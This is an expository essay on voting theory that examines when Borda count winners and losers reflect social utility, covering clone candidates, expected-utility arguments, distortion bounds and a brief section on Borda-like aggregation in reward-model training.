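Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only two candidates, A wins the Borda count by 60 to 40, and B is the Borda loser. Then B2, a near copy of B, enters the race, and everyone ranks B2 just below B. The 60 voters rank A, B, B2 and the 40 rank B, B2, A. The scores become 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for B2, so the former Borda loser wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B and 60% still rank A first. Adding B2 helps B here, whereas under plurality voting a similar candidate can hurt the original by splitting its votes.

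Maskin says that MIIA prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate who makes another lose when some voters move the spoiler from last place to first. B2 is nobody's first choice, so this definition does not cover the example.

Exchangeability fails here because B and B2 are known to be alike. One of B's supporters might get a utility of 10 from B, 9.9 from B2 and 0 from A. If the utilities were exchangeable, a voter would be just as likely to get 10 from B, 9.9 from A and 0 from B2, which is absurd when B and B2 are near copies. B2's position between B and A is no new evidence of how much the 40 voters prefer B to A, yet the Borda count doubles the gap between them on those ballots.

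Maskin's example has the same pattern. When the 45% rank z between x and y, every voter ranks z immediately below x. The ballots would be the same whether z is a copy of x or a different sort of candidate who happens to land there. If z is a different sort of candidate, z's position is some evidence that the 45% strongly prefer x to y, but if z is a copy, it is no evidence of that.

Maskin has a partial answer. If society chooses a voting rule long before it knows the candidates, any of them might turn out to be the copy, so exchangeability still holds. This is a reasonable defence of Borda as a voting rule, since a city has to adopt one before it knows who will run, though it assumes that parties will not nominate extra candidates to exploit the rule. It is a much weaker defence of using Borda to judge an election afterwards, because the person judging knows who stood and has no reason to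 ignore that two of the candidates were nearly identical.

In the 19-voter election, A won under IRV but was the Borda loser. Suppose a candidate A2 had also stood, and every voter had ranked A2 just below A. A would then get 35 points, B 32, C 31 and A2 16, making A the Borda winner even though no voter had changed their ranking of A, B and C. A would still win under IRV, which would eliminate A2 first and then proceed as before.

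Researchers therefore have to decide which candidates to include when they calculate Borda scores. For real elections with more than three candidates, McCune and Wilson run IRV eliminations until three remain and only then look for the Borda loser. They also use a version of the Scottish data with only one candidate per party, because parties there often run several candidates for the same council. These steps remove many nearly identical candidates, but the resulting scores compare the winner only with the other two finalists, not with everyone on the ballot.

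### Nehring's criticism and repair

One extra candidate was enough to overturn a 60% majority, and in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018), the economist Klaus Nehring shows that enough extra candidates can overturn any majority. Suppose 90% of voters prefer project b to project a, and someone adds slightly worse versions of a, which every voter ranks directly below a. Each version widens a's lead by one point on the ballots of the 10% who prefer a, but leaves b's one-point lead on the other ballots unchanged. With nine versions and 100 voters, 10 voters each give a 10 points more than b, and 90 voters each give b 1 point more than a, so a's 100-point advantage outweighs b's 90.

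If the new options are plainly inferior versions of a, such as the same project with a few pennies thrown away, Nehring sees no argument for switching to a. If people know nothing about the options except their labels, a's good results against the new options may be a slight reason to think better of it, but he finds it implausible that this should outweigh any majority, however large.

He traces the problem to the equal weight that the Borda count gives every rival. A head-to-head contest against a copy with no chance of winning counts as much as one against a serious opponent. Nehring's generalised Borda rules allow these weights to differ. A natural first step is to give zero weight to any candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

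His own proposal, the "Pluri-Borda" rule, weights each rival by its share of first places. A candidate's score is the probability that a random voter prefers the candidate to a second random voter's first choice, with half credit when that first choice is the candidate. In the clone example, the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for B2. A's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, and B's is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44, so A wins again.

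The same weights also remove the effect that Maskin wanted to keep. In his example no voter ranks z first, so Pluri-Borda gives z no weight and elects y in both columns. Pluri-Borda protects the result against copies of x, but it also discards whatever z's position shows about strength of preference.

In the 19-voter election, Pluri-Borda gives B 0.554, A 0.463 and C 0.458. B still scores highest, but C narrowly replaces A as the lowest. Adding A2 does not change these three scores, because no voter ranks A2 first.

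Nehring does not claim that his weights are ideal, and the rule has some odd results. Suppose 51% of voters rank X, Y, Z, 25% rank Y, Z, X and 24% rank Z, Y, X. Pluri-Borda elects Y, with 0.557 to X's 0.505, even though a majority ranks X first. If the 24% move Y to first place, Z loses all its weight and X wins by 0.505 to 0.495, so the added support makes Y lose. Y and Z are also clones here, and if Z withdraws, X wins by 51% to 49%. Nehring proves only that the rule is immune to clones who tie with each other head to head, and to candidates whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

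### Verdicts that depend on who else stood

Nehring's framework also helps to identify which Borda results depend on how the candidates are weighted. He says that one candidate "ordinally dominates" another if a majority prefers the first to the second and the first also gets more votes against every other rival than the second does. The dominating candidate then has the higher score whatever weights the rivals get. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich dominated Peltola because he beat her head to head and beat Palin by more than she did, so no reweighting of those three candidates would put Peltola ahead. In the 19-voter election, by contrast, neither B nor C dominates A. A beats B head to head and does better against B than C does, so calling A the weakest candidate depends on how much weight each contest gets.

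Even domination depends on which candidates run. Begich led Peltola by 11 Borda points per 100 Alaskan voters. If a near copy of Peltola had run and every voter had ranked the copy just below her, Peltola would have gained 100 points and Begich about 52. Peltola, the IRV winner, would also have won the Borda count, even though a majority would still have preferred Begich to her.

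## When the Borda winner maximises expected utility

Social utility can't be calculated from rankings alone, but someone who knew how utilities usually vary could calculate the average utility of a voter's first, second or third choice. Adding up these averages across all ballots gives an estimate of each candidate's social utility. If the averages fall in equal steps, the estimates put the candidates in the same order as a Borda count.

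### What each ballot position is worth

Suppose a voter's utility for each of m candidates is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the voter ranks the candidates from highest utility to lowest. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues show in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that the candidate in position k then has an expected utility of (m+1−k)/(m+1). With three candidates, this is 3/4 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/4 for third.

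To see why, put m+1 points at random on a circle. Cut the circle at one of them and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1. The cut point becomes both ends of the line, and the other m points are the voter's utilities. By symmetry, all m+1 gaps between neighbouring points have the same average length, 1/(m+1). The last-ranked candidate is one gap above 0, the next is two gaps above 0, and so on.

Multiplying these values by m+1 and subtracting 1 gives the Borda points, and neither step changes the order of the candidates. The Borda winner therefore has the highest expected social utility and the Borda loser has the lowest. In the 19-voter election, the expected totals are 10.5 for B, 9.25 for C and 8.75 for A. If the assumption about utilities is reasonable, this is a much stronger reason for calling A a weak winner than the custom of using Borda scores.

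Even then, the estimate can be wrong about a particular election. With 19 voters, A's expected total is only half a unit below C's, and the utilities behind each ballot vary around their averages, so there is nearly a 30% chance that A's actual total is higher. With 1,900 voters in the same proportions, the chance is less than one in a million.

### Laplace and Weber

Pierre-Simon Laplace made this argument about two hundred years ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined electors who each have an unlimited supply of balls and give every candidate a number of them in proportion to merit. The candidate with the most balls wins. A ranked ballot shows only the order of an elector's numbers. Laplace averaged over all the numbers that fit the ranking, treating them as equally likely, and found that the averages rise in equal steps from the last candidate to the first.

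Robert Weber took up the question in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), parts of which appear in endolith's *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*. Weber studied a "random society" in which every voter's utility for every candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. He measured how far a rule's average winner gets from a random choice (0%) towards the candidate with the most social utility (100%) when the electorate is very large. Weber called this "effectiveness", but it is better known as social utility efficiency. For the Borda count it is √(m/(m+1)), and for plurality voting it is √(3m)/(m+1):

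| Number of candidates | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.3% |

With two candidates, the Borda count and plurality voting are both majority votes, which fall short of 100% because they ignore how strongly voters feel. With more candidates, a full ranking indicates each voter's utilities more precisely, so the Borda count gets closer to 100%. Plurality voting uses only the first place on each ballot, which gives less and less information about the candidates as their number grows.

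Weber also found a rule for three candidates that has an efficiency of 87.5%, which is higher than the Borda count's. Each voter votes either for one candidate or against one, which amounts to approving of one candidate or two. This choice shows whether the voter's middle candidate is closer to the best or to the worst, which a ranking does not show. So even in Weber's random society, the Borda count is at most the best rule among those that use ranked ballots.

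### The general result

Boutilier and colleagues prove that, whether or not utilities are uniform, the best rule gives each ballot position points equal to the expected utility of a candidate ranked there. No other rule that uses only rankings, including rules with several rounds of counting such as IRV, has a higher expected social utility, whatever the number of voters.

The proof assumes that each voter's utilities are drawn independently of other voters' from the same probability distribution, and that this distribution treats all candidates alike. A single voter's utilities for different candidates can still be related, since some voters may like all the candidates and others none of them. Then a candidate's expected total utility is a sum of one term per voter, and each term depends only on where that voter ranked the candidate, so the rule that maximises it is a scoring rule.

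Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer reach the same formula in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (2011), under the stronger assumption that a voter's utilities for different candidates are also independent. They point out that with three candidates, any symmetric distribution leads to the Borda count, because the average middle utility is then halfway between the average highest and the average lowest.

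They also study how often a rule elects the best candidate and how often it avoids the worst, which bears more directly on weak winners. In their simulations with 2 to 100 voters and 3 to 7 candidates, the rule with the highest expected utility was also the most likely to elect the best candidate. When utilities are symmetric, results about electing the best candidate also apply to avoiding the worst.

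Very small electorates can be an exception. If two voters rank three candidates in opposite orders, the Borda count produces a three-way tie. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that, for one family of symmetric distributions, it is better to make second place worth slightly less. Only the two first choices then tie, which is better because each of them is more likely to be the best candidate than the one both voters rank second.

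### When the steps are unequal

Voters may care a lot about one candidate and little about the others. The exponential distribution is a simple model of this, because most of its values are small and a few are large. With three candidates and an average utility of 1, the expected utilities are 11/6 for first place, 5/6 for second and 1/3 for third. The gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, so if first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, second place should be worth 1/3, compared with 1/2 in a Borda count. Second place should also be worth 1/3 if every voter has the same total utility to divide among the three candidates and all divisions are equally likely.

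Let s be the value of second place on this scale. In the 19-voter election, A has 6 first places and 4 second places, so A's score is 6 + 4s. B's is 8 + 7s and C's is 5 + 8s. A and C tie when s is 1/4, and C comes last when s is smaller than that. The table shows what this means for several distributions:

| Distribution of utilities | Value of second place | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
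| Reversed exponential (a few very low values) | 2/3 | 8.67 | 12.67 | 10.33 | A |
| Uniform, normal or any other symmetric distribution | 1/2 | 8.00 | 11.50 | 9.00 | A |
| Exponential (a few high values) | 1/3 | 7.33 | 10.33 | 7.67 | A |
| Pareto with parameter 3 | 1/4 | 7.00 | 9.75 | 7.00 | A and C |
| Pareto with parameter 2.5 | 3/13 | 6.92 | 9.62 | 6.85 | C |

Pareto distributions, which economists often use to model large incomes, produce extreme values more often than the exponential does, especially when the parameter is low. B has the highest score in every row, and would for any s between 0 and 1. The claim that B is the best candidate is therefore much safer than the claim that A is the worst. The second claim depends on how often voters have one strong favourite and little preference between the other two, which the ballots don't show.

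With more than three candidates, a symmetric distribution does not guarantee equal steps between ranks. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, calculates the best points for seven candidates when utilities are normally distributed. On a scale from 1 for first place to −1 for last, they are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1, while Borda's are 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1. The normal distribution puts most utilities near the average, so the differences between candidates are small in the middle of the ranking and larger near the top and bottom.

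When utilities follow an exponential distribution, the scores that maximise expected utility differ more from Borda scores as the number of candidates grows. The step from second to first place is twice the step from third to second, three times the step from fourth to third, and so on. With 20 candidates, tenth place should be worth 20% of first place, but the Borda count gives it 53%.

Data can help show how much such differences matter for choosing a winner. Boutilier and colleagues treated people's ratings of jokes as utilities, using the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 people who had rated all eight. From 100 groups of 100 people, they computed the points for each place that would have chosen the best jokes in those groups. These points are quite unlike Borda's. Second place is worth 60% of first, seventh place is worth 40% of first, and eighth place is worth nothing.

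They then tried several rules on 406 new groups. With either the computed points or Borda's, the best joke's total rating was on average less than 0.9% higher than the winner's. The computed points did slightly worse than Borda's because they fitted the first 100 groups too closely. At least for jokes, getting the points exactly right made little difference to which one won. The experiment did not test whether the lowest-scoring joke was the worst.

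Percentages like these also make every rule look good. Boutilier and colleagues report average losses well below 1% for the Borda count when utilities are uniform. But with 100 such voters and three candidates, even a random choice would lose only about 5%, because all three candidates have nearly the same total utility. Weber's measure avoids this problem by counting a random choice as 0%.

### Large electorates

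If each voter draws utilities independently from a distribution that treats all candidates alike, every ranking is equally common on average. In a large electorate, all candidates then have almost the same average utility, so it hardly matters who wins. Pivato considers this assumption unrealistic and uses a model that allows any set of ballots, including very lopsided ones.

This model starts with the voters' rankings and generates utilities to match them. For each voter, Pivato draws as many random utilities as there are candidates, sorts them, and gives the highest to the voter's first choice, the next highest to the second choice, and so on. The model then multiplies each voter's utilities by another random number, which represents how much that voter has at stake compared with others. Someone who wants to maximise social utility knows only the rankings and the distribution of the utilities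 before they are multiplied.

Pivato proves that, with a large enough electorate, the scoring rule based on expected utilities almost certainly elects a candidate whose average utility per voter is as close as one likes to the highest available. With three candidates and a symmetric distribution, that rule is the Borda count. This confirms a conjecture that Apesteguia and colleagues based on their simulations. It is also stronger than a result about expected values, because it applies to a particular large election, where the Borda winner will very probably have the highest average utility or close to it.

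The theorem requires the random utilities to have a finite variance and to be independent of each other, of the voter's ranking and of other voters' utilities. The multipliers must also be independent, with the same average for every voter and a limit on their variance. Pivato notes that statistical tables give the right points for most common distributions, but that only evidence about real voters can show which distribution to use.

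### How realistic the assumptions are

All of these results rely on the assumption that second place has the same value for every candidate, so clones cause the same problem here as in Maskin's argument. The assumption can also fail without clones, since second place for an unpopular candidate may be worth very little if the only remaining rival is even worse.

The assumption that voters are independent matters most for the strength of their feelings. Pivato's theorem applies however similar the rankings are, even if voters copy each other's. But if a scandal makes everyone who ranks a certain candidate last dislike that candidate far more than last place usually implies, the scores overestimate the candidate's utility on all of those ballots, and adding more voters does not correct the error.

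Social utility also requires comparing one person's benefit with another's. Pivato assumes that such comparisons are meaningful but that nobody knows how to make them precisely. In a large electorate, the differences between voters average out if the supporters of every candidate have, on average, equally much at stake, but not if one group has more to gain or lose. In the 19-voter election with uniform utilities, suppose that the election matters twice as much to the six voters who rank A first as to everyone else. The expected totals become 13.25 for A, 13.5 for B and 10.75 for C, which puts A almost level with B.

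Scoring rules also cannot capture how many of the candidates each voter likes. One voter may be fairly happy with 60% of the candidates and reject the rest, while another likes only 10%. They could submit identical rankings, even though third place out of five means approval from the first voter and rejection from the second. Pivato shows that if voters see candidates as either good or bad in this way, approval voting in a large electorate almost certainly elects a candidate with the highest social utility or close to it.

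Even if all these assumptions hold, the ballots must also be honest. Laplace thought the Borda count would be the best method of election if electors considered only merit. But he observed that even honest people tend to rank their favourite's most dangerous rivals last, which gives mediocre candidates a great advantage, and that institutions had abandoned the method for this reason. This objection is weaker when researchers calculate Borda scores from an IRV election, because under IRV, moving a rival from second place to last cannot help a voter's favourite.

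Incomplete ballots are easier to deal with. Suppose a voter lists only one of three candidates and the omission gives no information about which of the other two the voter prefers. Each of them is equally likely to be second or third, so each should get the average value of those two places. In a Borda count this is half a point, one of the three conventions McCune and Wilson try. But if voters leave off the candidates they strongly dislike, half a point is too much.

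### When the Condorcet winner is best

Pivato also describes conditions under which the Condorcet winner has the highest social utility. For any two candidates a and b, each voter's utility difference is the utility of a minus the utility of b. A majority prefers a if the median difference is positive, and a has more social utility if the mean difference is positive. Pivato calls a set of utilities "reasonable" if the median and the mean have the same sign for every pair of candidates. In that case, a Condorcet winner exists and maximises social utility.

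The condition fails in the earlier example where 51 voters would gain a little from X's election and 49 would gain much more from Y's. It always fails when majorities form a cycle, as in the 19-voter election. A can't have more social utility than B, B more than C and C more than A, so at least one of the three majorities there prefers a candidate with no more social utility than the rival.

The condition does hold in some plausible models. One is a large electorate whose utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, as long as no two candidates have the same average utility. The difference in utility between any two candidates is then distributed symmetrically, so its median equals its mean. Pivato gives a similar result for voters who prefer policies closer to their own positions, if those positions are spread evenly around a centre.

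These results and the theorem about scoring rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same ballots. In Maskin's example, where 55% of voters rank y, x, z and 45% rank x, z, y, y is the Condorcet winner but x is the Borda winner. If each voter's utilities are three independent draws from a uniform distribution, the average utility is about 0.61 for x and 0.53 for y, so x is the better choice.

But the same ballots could come from a normal distribution in which z is a slightly worse copy of x. In that case y has more social utility, because most voters prefer y.

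### Structured preferences

Few proofs cover the best points to use when voters' utilities are related, so Armstrong and Mattei looked for them by computer. They simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates, used three search methods to find the points that produced the most social utility, and then tested those points on 20,000 new elections. When voters' utilities were independent and the simulation treated all candidates alike, the search found points close to the expected utilities, which are the best points in theory.

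They then made some candidates generally better than others, while keeping voters independent. As the differences in quality grew, the best points moved away from the expected utilities, but the choice of rule also mattered less. When the differences were large, every scoring rule they tried did nearly as well as possible, except the one that counts only last places.

The results were different when Armstrong and Mattei placed voters and candidates at random in a space and made utility fall with the distance between them. In most of these simulations, the best points to award for each ballot position were far from that position's expected utility. In such a model, other people's ballots help to locate a candidate, and so to estimate how much a particular voter would benefit if that candidate won. An average for each ballot position leaves out this information.

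When the points were spread evenly through a line, a square or a higher-dimensional cube, the Borda count still produced almost as much social utility as the best scoring rule the search could find. Armstrong and Mattei suggest that Borda or something close to it may be exactly optimal there. They have no proof, and the usual derivation does not explain the result because these voters' utilities are not independent. They also compared only scoring rules, so a Condorcet method might do better with the same voters.

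## Worst-case loss of utility

The Borda count's good record on expected utility depends on assumptions about how voters' utilities vary. Computer scientists have studied how much social utility a voting rule could lose if the utilities behind the ballots were as unfavourable as possible. By this measure, the Borda count can do extremely badly, while plurality voting does about as well as any rule that does not use chance.

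### Distortion

A voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's social utility to the winner's, over all sets of ballots and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 3 always elects someone with at least a third of the best candidate's social utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys later research.

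Some loss is unavoidable even with two candidates. Suppose 50 voters prefer A to B, 50 prefer B to A, and A wins the tie. A's supporters might be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each candidate, while B's supporters get 1 from B and 0 from A. Total utility is then about 25 for A and 75 for B, a ratio of 3.

Without a limit on utilities, the ratio could be arbitrarily large, because one voter could have a million times as much at stake as everyone else combined. Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1, a convention that *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still follows. Voters can divide this total among the candidates in any way that fits their rankings.

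### How badly a Borda winner can do

Suppose 100 voters rank four candidates:

| Number of voters | 50 | 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B |
| Second choice | C | C |
| Third choice | D | D |
| Fourth choice | B | A |

C wins the Borda count with 200 points, to 150 each for A and B and 100 for D. But the voters may care about little besides their first choice. If each voter gets a utility of 0.98 from their first choice, 0.01 from C, 0.01 from D and nothing from their last choice, A and B each have a total utility of 49, and C has 1. If the first choice is instead worth 0.998, and C and D are worth 0.001 each, A has 499 times as much utility as C. The ratio has no upper limit, so the Borda count's distortion is infinite.

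With three candidates, a candidate needs at least one first-place vote to win a Borda count outright, and one can be enough. If 50 voters rank A > C > B, another 50 rank B > C > A, and one ranks C > A > B, then C wins with 102 points to A's 101 and B's 100. Suppose the last voter assigns each candidate a utility of 1/3, while the others assign 1 to their first choice and 0 to the rest. C's total utility is then 1/3 and A's is 50 1/3, which is 151 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of voters.

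In the 19-voter election, the convention doesn't determine whether the Borda winner, B, or the Borda loser, A, has more total utility. B's total could be 5.25 times A's, but A's could also be four times B's. Suppose that B's eight supporters value all three candidates equally, A's six supporters care only about A, the four who rank C, A, B value C and A equally, and the last voter cares only about C. Then A's total is 10.67 and B's is 2.67.

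### Why plurality has a limit

Anshelevich and colleagues give a short proof that plurality's distortion is at most m², where m is the number of candidates. The plurality winner gets at least 1/m of the first-place votes, and each voter's first choice is worth at least 1/m to that voter. The winner's average utility per voter is therefore at least 1/m², and no candidate's average can be more than 1. With four candidates, the best one has at most 16 times the plurality winner's utility.

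No rule that always elects the same candidate from the same ballots can do much better. Suppose there are ten candidates and 80 voters. Eight of the candidates have ten first places each. The other two, Y and Z, are each second on 40 ballots, and voters with the same first choice also have the same second choice. If a rule elects Y or Z, the winner's total utility may be zero, because voters may value only their first choice. Suppose it instead elects one of the other eight, say X, whose supporters rank Z second. Those ten supporters may value all ten candidates equally, and X may be worth nothing to everyone else, which gives X a total of 1. The 40 voters who rank Y second may value Y as much as their first choice, which gives Y a total of 21. The unavoidable ratio between the best candidate's total and the winner's grows roughly as the square of the number of candidates.

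IRV's distortion is also finite, for a similar reason. An eliminated candidate never has more votes than the eventual winner, so each elimination can at most double the winner's votes. To reach half the votes after m−2 eliminations, the winner must start with at least 1/2^(m−1) of the first-place votes. With four candidates and complete ballots, the winner starts with at least an eighth of them, so the distortion is at most 32.

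These results do not make plurality a good rule, because the limit of 16 would still allow a terrible winner and plurality can elect a Condorcet loser. The convention also favours rules that count first places, because a voter who likes only one candidate can give that candidate 1, while a voter who likes three equally can give each at most 1/3. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider it a major drawback of the framework that it recommends plurality while assigning infinite distortion to the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

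Rules that use chance can do better, though Boutilier and colleagues prove that the distortion of such rules must still grow at least as fast as √m. They also describe a simple lottery that comes close to this bound. Half the time, it picks a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to the candidate's score, where each ballot gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

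### Averages and worst cases

The Borda count can be excellent on average and still have infinite distortion, because the two standards rest on different assumptions about the utilities behind the same ballots. In the four-candidate election, if utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, C is the best choice, with an expected total of 60, compared with 50 for A and B and 40 for D. The worst case requires nearly every voter to get almost no utility from their second choice. Under the uniform assumption, the chance that a given voter's second choice is worth less than 0.01 is about four in a million.

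That calculation assumes voters are independent, which they may not be. If the electorate is split into two hostile camps that each care only about their own candidate winning, second place could be worth very little to all 100 voters for the same reason. The tiny probability therefore understates how relevant the worst case is to a polarised election.

As a compromise, *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) looks for a rule that does well on every possible set of ballots, averaging over the utilities behind those ballots. The paper assumes that all utilities are drawn independently from a single distribution between 0 and 1 that the rule's designer does not know.

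With m candidates, their rule, binomial voting, gives the candidate in position k as many points as there are ways to choose k or more items from m. With four candidates, the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1. The points are proportional to the chance that a candidate in that position gives the voter more than the median utility. This chance is the same for every continuous distribution of utilities, so the designer does not need to know the distribution.

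Binomial voting always achieves at least ν/2 of the highest possible expected utility, where ν is the median of the utility distribution. For uniform utilities this guarantees only one quarter, and the Borda count is already optimal in that case. If most utilities are close to zero, the guarantee is close to zero too. With three candidates, binomial voting gives 7, 4 and 1 points, which are equally spaced, so it is equivalent to the Borda count. In the four-candidate example it also elects C, with 1,100 points to 800 each for A and B. Binomial voting therefore mostly supports using the Borda count in small elections, and it does not protect against voters who all care only about their first choice.

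### Utility as closeness

A second version of distortion uses a spatial model, as McCune and Wilson's simulations do, but the positions of the voters and candidates are unknown. Each voter's loss from a candidate's election is the distance between them. The space can have any number of dimensions, as long as going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Distortion here is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest such total for any candidate.

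This assumption limits how bad a winner can be. Suppose a share p of the voters prefer W to X, and W and X are 1 unit apart. Each of those voters is at least half a unit from X, so X's average distance from the electorate is at least p/2. The remaining voters are each at most 1 unit farther from W than from X, so W's average distance exceeds X's by at most 1−p. W's average distance is therefore at most 2/p − 1 times X's.

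In the four-candidate election, half the voters prefer C to A and half prefer C to B, so C's total distance is at most three times the best candidate's. Under the first framework, the ratio for the same ballots was unlimited. A Condorcet winner beats each rival by a majority, so its ratio is below 3.

Both a plurality winner and a Borda winner can have much less support against the best candidate. At least 1/m of voters rank the plurality winner first, so at least that share prefers it to any given rival. The same minimum applies to a Borda winner W against any rival X. Each voter who prefers W gives it at most m−1 more points than X, and each voter who prefers X gives X at least one more point than W, so W can match X's score only if at least 1/m of voters prefer W. Substituting p = 1/m into the formula gives a limit of 2m−1 for both rules.

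Clones can bring the Borda count close to that limit. Suppose 74 voters are at the same point as X, 26 are halfway between X and W, and W has two clones, W2 and W3, at W's point. The 74 rank the candidates X, W, W2, W3. The 26 are equally distant from all four and rank them W, W2, W3, X. W wins the Borda count by 226 points to X's 222, although 74% of voters rank X first. The voters' total distance from W is 87 and from X is 13, a ratio of 6.7, just below the limit of 7. IRV and plurality both elect X. Plurality's worst case is the reverse, when several clones of the better candidate split the vote.

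This table compares the two frameworks. "Order m²" means that the distortion grows in proportion to m².

| Rule | Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | Utility is closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Order m² | 2m−1 |
| Borda | No finite bound | 2m−1 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | No finite bound | 5 |
| IRV | At most m × 2^(m−1) | Between order √(log m) and order log m |
| Best rule without chance | Order m² | 3 |

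Plurality goes from one of the best rules to one of the worst, and Copeland overtakes it. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) shows that IRV's limit is even lower in simple spaces. On a line, it is at most 15 however many candidates there are, while the limit of 2m−1 for plurality and Borda remains exact. These results favour IRV in races with many candidates, but they do not settle which rule has the better worst case with three or four.

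Researchers took several years to find a rule that achieves the best possible limit of 3. One such rule is Plurality Veto, which gives each candidate one token per first-place vote. Voters take turns removing a token from whichever remaining candidate they like least, and the candidate with the last token wins. For rules that use chance, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that the best limit is between 2.112 and 2.753.

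The order changes again when rules are judged by how many voters find the winner acceptable. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019) measures the gap between the share of voters who accept the most widely accepted candidate and the share who accept the winner. With four candidates, the worst-case gap is 75 percentage points for plurality, 94 for IRV, and 100, the maximum possible, for Copeland.

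### Voters who do not rank by their own utility alone

The Borda count's distortion is infinite only if voters rank candidates exactly in order of their own utility. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) considers voters who also give some weight to everyone else's benefit. If every voter gives that at least weight γ, Borda's distortion with m candidates is at most m(1−γ)/γ + 1, the same limit as for plurality. With four candidates and equal weight on private and public benefit, the limit is 5.

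Random errors help as well. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a voter ranks X above Y with probability 1/(1+e^(−βd)), where d is the utility of X minus the utility of Y. A higher β means that rankings follow utility more closely. They prove that in a large electorate, Borda's distortion is at most β(1+e^(−β))/(1−e^(−β)), however many candidates there are. Copeland has the same limit. Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a limit for Borda equal to the square of half this amount:

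| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a candidate worth 1 above one worth 0 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Alipour and Goyal's limit for Borda | 2.16 | 5.07 |
| Gölz and colleagues' limit for Borda | 1.17 | 6.42 |

The newer limit is an improvement only when β is above about 3.8. For noisier voters, the older one is tighter.

The four-candidate election shows why errors help. If voters get a utility of 1 from their first choice and 0 from the other three, then with β = 5 they nearly always rank their favourite first, but they order the others at random instead of all putting C second. The expected Borda scores become about 199 for A and B and 101 for C and D, so C no longer wins. Across many ballots, the frequency of errors indicates how strongly voters feel, which can't be inferred from exact rankings.

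This works only if errors are independent and depend on utility as the model assumes. If a party tells its supporters to rank C second and they do so without caring about C, the original problem returns. It also returns as β increases, because the limit grows without bound.

Plurality does worse than Borda under this model when there are many candidates. Alipour and Goyal's results imply that plurality's distortion is at least about 49 with 100 candidates and β = 5. But their lower bound for plurality exceeds their upper bound for Borda only with 13 or more candidates, so the results do not show that Borda is safer in a typical race with three or four. Alipour and Goyal do not analyse IRV.

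Voter errors also change the results when utility is measured by how close a voter is to the winner. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) studies voters whose chance of ranking one candidate above another depends on the ratio of their distances to the two. In a version that uses squared distances, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, and Borda's stays below a fixed limit for any number of candidates. Plurality Veto, which is optimal when voters make no errors, gets worse as candidates are added.

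### Borda counts in the training of language models

The same model of noisy choice is standard in training AI chatbots. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a "reward model" that gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if people with varied preferences compare all pairs equally often, these scores rank the answers by Borda count. This happens because the best-fitting scores match each answer's overall share of wins. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though the information would benefit poorer students far more than it would inconvenience the rest.

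Gölz and colleagues apply their limits for the Borda count to this kind of training. They also find that the distortion of training with a reward model can grow exponentially with β when the trained model is kept close to the original one, as developers usually do. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. Even under the same constraint, its distortion is at most half of Alipour and Goyal's limit for Borda, so at most 2.53 at β = 5.

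## Simulated elections

Expected utilities and worst cases are two ways of dealing with benefits that nobody can observe. A simulation avoids this problem by using invented voters. The researcher assigns each voter a utility for every candidate, fills in ballots that rank the candidates by utility, and counts them under several rules. Because the researcher knows all the utilities, they can easily check whether a rule elected the best candidate, the worst or someone in between.

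In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman argue that a rule that often elects the best candidate in simulations is likely to do so in real elections too. They caution that the results depend on how the researcher generates the voters' preferences, and that real voters may not vote sincerely. They tested 54 rules on six kinds of simulated electorate, two of which used survey data. Most rules elected the best candidate about equally often, but plurality was one of the few that did poorly.

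### Merrill's social utility efficiency

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, compared seven rules in Weber's random society and in a spatial model, which draws the positions of voters and candidates on one or more political issues from normal distributions. Merrill varied the numbers of voters, candidates and issues, the correlation between issues, and how widely candidates were spread relative to voters.

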